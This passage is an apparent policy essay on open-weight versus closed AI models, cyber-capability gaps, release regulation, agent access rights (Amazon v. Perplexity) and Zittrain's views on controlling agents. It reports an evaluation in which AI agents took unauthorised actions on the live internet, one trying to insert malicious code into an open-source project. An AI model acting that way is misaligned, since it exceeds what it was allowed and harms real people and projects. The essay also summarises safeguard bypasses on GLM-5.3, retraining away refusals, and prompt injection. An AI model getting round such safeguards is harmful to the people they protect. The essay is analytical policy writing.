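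Smaller models are more like PC software. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier.

A downloaded model also falls behind newer models within months, although its own performance does not decline. Complementors who want both openness and good performance therefore need someone to keep publishing new weights. No licence obliges a developer to do that, just as Android's licence does not oblige Google to publish its next version.

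### What app makers do with OpenAI's models

A language model is less dependable for developers to build on than an operating system's print command, which does the same job every time. *Complementor Value Co-Creation in Generative AI Platform Ecosystems* (Heimburg, Schreieck and Wiesche, 2025), a case study of OpenAI's complementors, traces this difficulty to two features of generative AI. The technology is open-ended, so complementors have no standard functions to build on, and inscrutable, so they struggle to get the output they want consistently.

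The complementors had four ways of coping, which a hypothetical recipe app can illustrate:

1. They write standing instructions for the model. The recipe app might tell it to list allergens every time.
2. They supply context data, such as what is in the user's fridge.
3. They curate what users type. The app could replace the blank text box with a few questions about diet and cooking time.
4. They revise the output. A conventional program could reject any recipe with nuts in it before a user with an allergy sees it.

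Heimburg and colleagues distinguish complements embedded in the platform, such as a customised version of ChatGPT that people use inside ChatGPT, from stand-alone ones, such as a separate recipe app. The methods available to a complementor, and how well they worked together, depended on the kind of complement.

The case study suggests that complementors put much of their effort into managing how a model behaves, but a study of one platform cannot show how often these methods succeed, or whether builders on open-weight models do better. If the owner replaces the model, the recipe app's instructions may stop working well even though nobody has banned the app. A developer with downloaded weights can keep using the old model for as long as it is useful.

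### The current gap

That independence comes with a weaker model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score on an index of AI progress. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it had grown only because time had passed without a better open model. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

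The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the closed models on Epoch AI's tests. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months for earlier models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so these figures do not show that the gap shrank and then grew again.

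Some of these comparisons may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not. Raschka also points out that the closed labs may have reached the same scores sooner with models they had not released.

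A three-month delay hardly matters to someone writing a recipe app, but it matters much more to people trying to repair software before criminals can break into it.

### The case for restricting release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. It gave the model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic expected other developers to catch up, so it wanted defenders to have a head start (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

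The head start lasted about five months. GLM-5.3 has similar abilities, and anyone can download it. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that did not work on Anthropic's protected models. They acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, which is a reason for caution about these results, but the non-profit SaferAI reached a similar conclusion about the previous version, GLM-5.2. SaferAI found that the model refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

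Better safeguards would help only up to a point. The owner of a hosted model can run a separate filter on its own servers and ban customers who misuse the model. People who download a model's weights can skip the filter and retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that open-weight models are now so close to the best closed ones that it makes little difference whether one company restricts its own. That is true if the aim is to keep criminals from ever having a model that can find software flaws, but a delay can still be valuable. If a new model can find 600 flaws in a program and the maintainers can fix 100 a month, a five-month head start leaves attackers 100 flaws instead of 600. If the maintainers can fix only 20 a month, it leaves 500. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how quickly maintainers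 can fix shared software. OpenSSL had only one full-time programmer in 2014, who would have fixed few of the flaws in that time.

Moonshot tried another approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that, before publishing the weights, the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) and deliberately reduced it. This is more robust than a filter because the ability is no longer readily available in the downloaded copy. However, someone with enough data and computing power could try to train it back in, and defenders also lose a useful tool.

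### The case for open weights

Nobody can take back an open-weight model once it has been released, which is why defenders value open weights and also why critics worry about them. Horasis' *The New Landlords* (2026) describes a hospital that could run such a model without any patient record leaving the building, a ministry that could run one without asking permission, and a student who could use a borrowed server. The hospital and the ministry might accept a slightly worse model to be sure that a foreign company cannot switch it off.

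Armilla's *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* calls the ability to move to one's own copy of a model an "exit right". It gives a business some bargaining power over the company whose hosted model it uses now, even if the business never moves. Windsurf's customers would have suffered less if an equally good model had been available to download.

Another argument for open models is cost. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that companies will increasingly use them for repetitive automated work that does not need the most capable model. This fits the evidence on the gap, but it is a fairly modest sort of generativity, since Zittrain's defence of openness rested on uses that nobody had planned. Open weights help most with unplanned uses that require changing the model itself or that the big AI companies forbid. Some of the forbidden uses are dangerous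 and others are only commercially inconvenient, and an open-weight developer cannot allow the second kind without also allowing the first.

### What approval before release would mean

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Congress has not passed, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Such a rule would burden open-weight models much more than hosted ones, even if it set the same standard for both.

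A regulator could approve a hosted model on condition that its owner filters dangerous requests, keeps records and reports problems. If the filters failed, the regulator could withdraw its approval and the owner could switch the model off. These conditions do little once people have downloaded a model's weights. Before approving an open-weight model, the regulator would have to judge what it could do if a determined person removed its safeguards, and could not undo the release afterwards. A cautious official would probably refuse or delay approval of the most capable open-weight models. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) found that the EU's AI Act has significant gaps because developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights.

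An American rule would also have little power over the leading open-weight developers, which are Chinese. The government could stop American companies from hosting an unapproved model, and most hospitals and ministries would obey, but criminals would download it anyway. The strongest reason to include open weights despite this is that American companies have the most capable models, so the most dangerous weights anyone could publish today are probably theirs.

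Requiring approval before release comes close to the "license to code" that Zittrain feared, but he was worried about ordinary programs, most of which are harmless. Lawmakers could limit the damage to openness by requiring approval only above a high threshold, so that a student who modifies a small model would not need it. They could also let developers publish weights after a fixed period of hosted use, which would give defenders time to prepare without keeping the model closed permanently.

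### Agents on other companies' websites

An AI agent is a system that takes a goal from its user and carries out the steps itself, such as comparing flights and booking one. It usually needs to use other companies' websites to do this, and many of those companies do not want agents on their sites.

In *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, Matt Boulos (2025) argues that the law should make platforms accept AI agents. He observes that Amazon blocks ChatGPT and other AI tools, and that Salesforce changed its terms so that companies like the AI search firm Glean could not use data from its messaging service, Slack. Platforms already use AI on their customers, for example to set the highest fare a traveller will pay. An agent loyal to the traveller could counter this by checking every airline, but only if the airlines give it access.

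Boulos considers existing law inadequate. Antitrust law corrects abuses of monopoly, but companies without monopolies also refuse access to agents. Discrimination law protects particular groups, but a site that blocks every agent treats all its users alike. Boulos wants people to have a specific right to reach their own data and the systems they depend on, using whatever tool they choose. The ACCESS Act, a bipartisan bill before Congress, would grant part of this right by requiring large platforms to provide an interface through which a user's agent could review the personal data they hold and potentially remove it. Boulos is head of policy at Imbue, a company that makes agent tools, so his employer would benefit from such laws.

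A right of access would help users only if their agents served their interests. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) argues for agents controlled by users rather than platforms. Amazon's shopping assistant can search Amazon well, but Amazon has no reason to have it send shoppers to a cheaper shop.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon's lawyer set out the platform's case in a letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), the fullest reply to arguments like Boulos's. Kaba complained that Perplexity disguised Comet as Google's Chrome browser. When Amazon blocked Comet in August 2025, Perplexity released a version within 24 hours that got around the block.

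Kaba made three further points:

- **Security.** Comet could read customers' accounts, and researchers had shown that attackers could hijack it. One method, prompt injection, hides instructions in a web page or message so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user.
- **Quality.** The agent might not choose the best price or delivery, and did not offer to add an item to an order already on its way.
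- **Cost.** Amazon had to trace Comet's activity, build defences, and start again each time Perplexity evaded them.

The security argument is good, since an agent with access to someone's account can do a lot of damage before the owner notices. The cost argument is weaker. Amazon spent the money because Comet did not identify itself, so the spending is not evidence that an agent that did would be expensive to serve. As for quality, customers who find that Comet shops badly can stop using it.

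Amazon also has an advertising motive that is not mentioned in the letter. It sold about $56 billion of advertising in 2024, much of it as sponsored products in search results, which are of little use to an agent looking for the cheapest batteries. Perplexity accused Amazon of using legal threats to "block innovation and make life worse for people", according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

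Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 it won an order barring Comet's assistant from Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on August 4 because of how Comet works, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Comet runs on the user's own computer. When the user asks for a product, the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon, with the assistant as a tool.

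An agent that ran entirely on its maker's servers might fare worse, because those servers would connect to Amazon directly. At least in this case, it mattered legally that the user's computer could run a third-party browser.

The judges stressed that their ruling was narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asked what the ruling means for Perplexity's users, since Amazon might now have claims against them instead.

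Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), so Comet can keep shopping while the case continues in the trial court.

The outcome is a little like the Hush-A-Phone decision, which treated a plastic cup as the customer's own way of using the telephone. But AT&T had to allow the cup, whereas Amazon is still free to detect and block Comet, so Perplexity's users have not gained the right of access that Boulos wants.

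### Who governs the agents' protocols

Agents would not need screenshots if websites gave them more direct access. The best-known method is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024 as a set of rules for connecting AI models to outside data and tools. A calendar company that follows the protocol can let any compatible agent add appointments without writing separate software for each AI company.

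In December 2025, Anthropic transferred ownership of MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the non-profit Linux Foundation. The new foundation's board handles money and membership, while the protocol's maintainers make the technical decisions. Google had already given the Linux Foundation its Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents from different makers work together.

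This is better for openness than a protocol that one company can change at will, and it resembles the arrangement that has worked well for Valkey. The biggest AI companies still pay for much of the work, so they are likely to have more influence than a hobbyist. More importantly, a neutral protocol does not oblige any service to give agents access. Amazon could adopt MCP and admit only the agents of companies that share their revenue with it. Gmail can likewise decide who may connect to it, even though email protocols are open to everyone.

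### Zittrain on controlling agents

Zittrain addressed agents in a 2024 article for *The Atlantic*, *We Need to Control AI Agents Now*. *Controlling AI Agents* (2024), a page from the Berkman Klein Center, his research centre at Harvard, quotes him as thinking of agency as a set of "dials", and he does not draw a sharp line between agents and other software. The dials roughly measure how vague a goal the system can work from, how much it can do in the outside world, and how long it can run unattended.

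He was especially worried about agents that keep running after their owners have forgotten them. One remedy was to limit each agent's running time or number of actions to suit its purpose. Another was to label agents' internet traffic, with something like a licence plate for those that could have a large effect. A workshop he later helped organise took up the same idea. The Berkman Klein Center lists among its questions whether agents should have "license plates" and how anonymous these should be.

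Much of this fits his earlier view. In 2008 he accepted some control to prevent something worse, and an expiry date is a light control that leaves people free to write any agent they like. A licence plate would help to trace an agent that had caused trouble but, unlike Google's check on Android developers, would not determine who may publish software.

But he once championed the procrastination principle, and in the 2024 article he calls for action now. In 2008 he mainly feared gatekeepers, but with agents he is at least as concerned that nobody will be in charge. Addressing one worry can worsen the other. If Comet carried an identifying label, Amazon could trace an attack more easily, but it could also quickly block every Comet user. Labels would therefore be safer for openness alongside a rule about when a site may refuse a labelled agent.

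### Where the comparison with the PC fails

In Zittrain's worst case for the PC, a worm erased hard drives, but people with backups could have recovered their data. If an AI model gave serious help to someone making a biological weapon, the result could be an epidemic, whose deaths can't be reversed, and the harm would fall mostly on people who had never used the model.

Good and bad uses are also harder to separate in a model than on a PC. A PC owner can delete a virus and keep a spreadsheet program because the two are separate programs. But defenders and attackers need the same skill from a model, which is the ability to find security flaws.

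Agents can also do harm that nobody intended. Every PC virus was written by someone, although Morris did not mean his worm to spread so fast. Schneier, in *Entries Tagged "AI"*, quotes an AI Security Institute report on a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, and in the most serious one the agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and an OpenAI model with its misuse filters turned off took the other two. Both models are closed, so keeping weights private does not prevent this kind of harm, although it does let the owner correct the model afterwards.

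These differences matter much less for a small model that sorts invoices, so they are a reason to treat the most capable models differently but not to lock down every model.

AI models may also change what people should want from ordinary software. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the updated browser reaches users, and anyone who reads the code can work out the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers can respond by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them, but only because most people's browsers accept automatic updates. Attacks this cheap make this tether to the developer more valuable, even on a computer that runs whatever software its owner likes.
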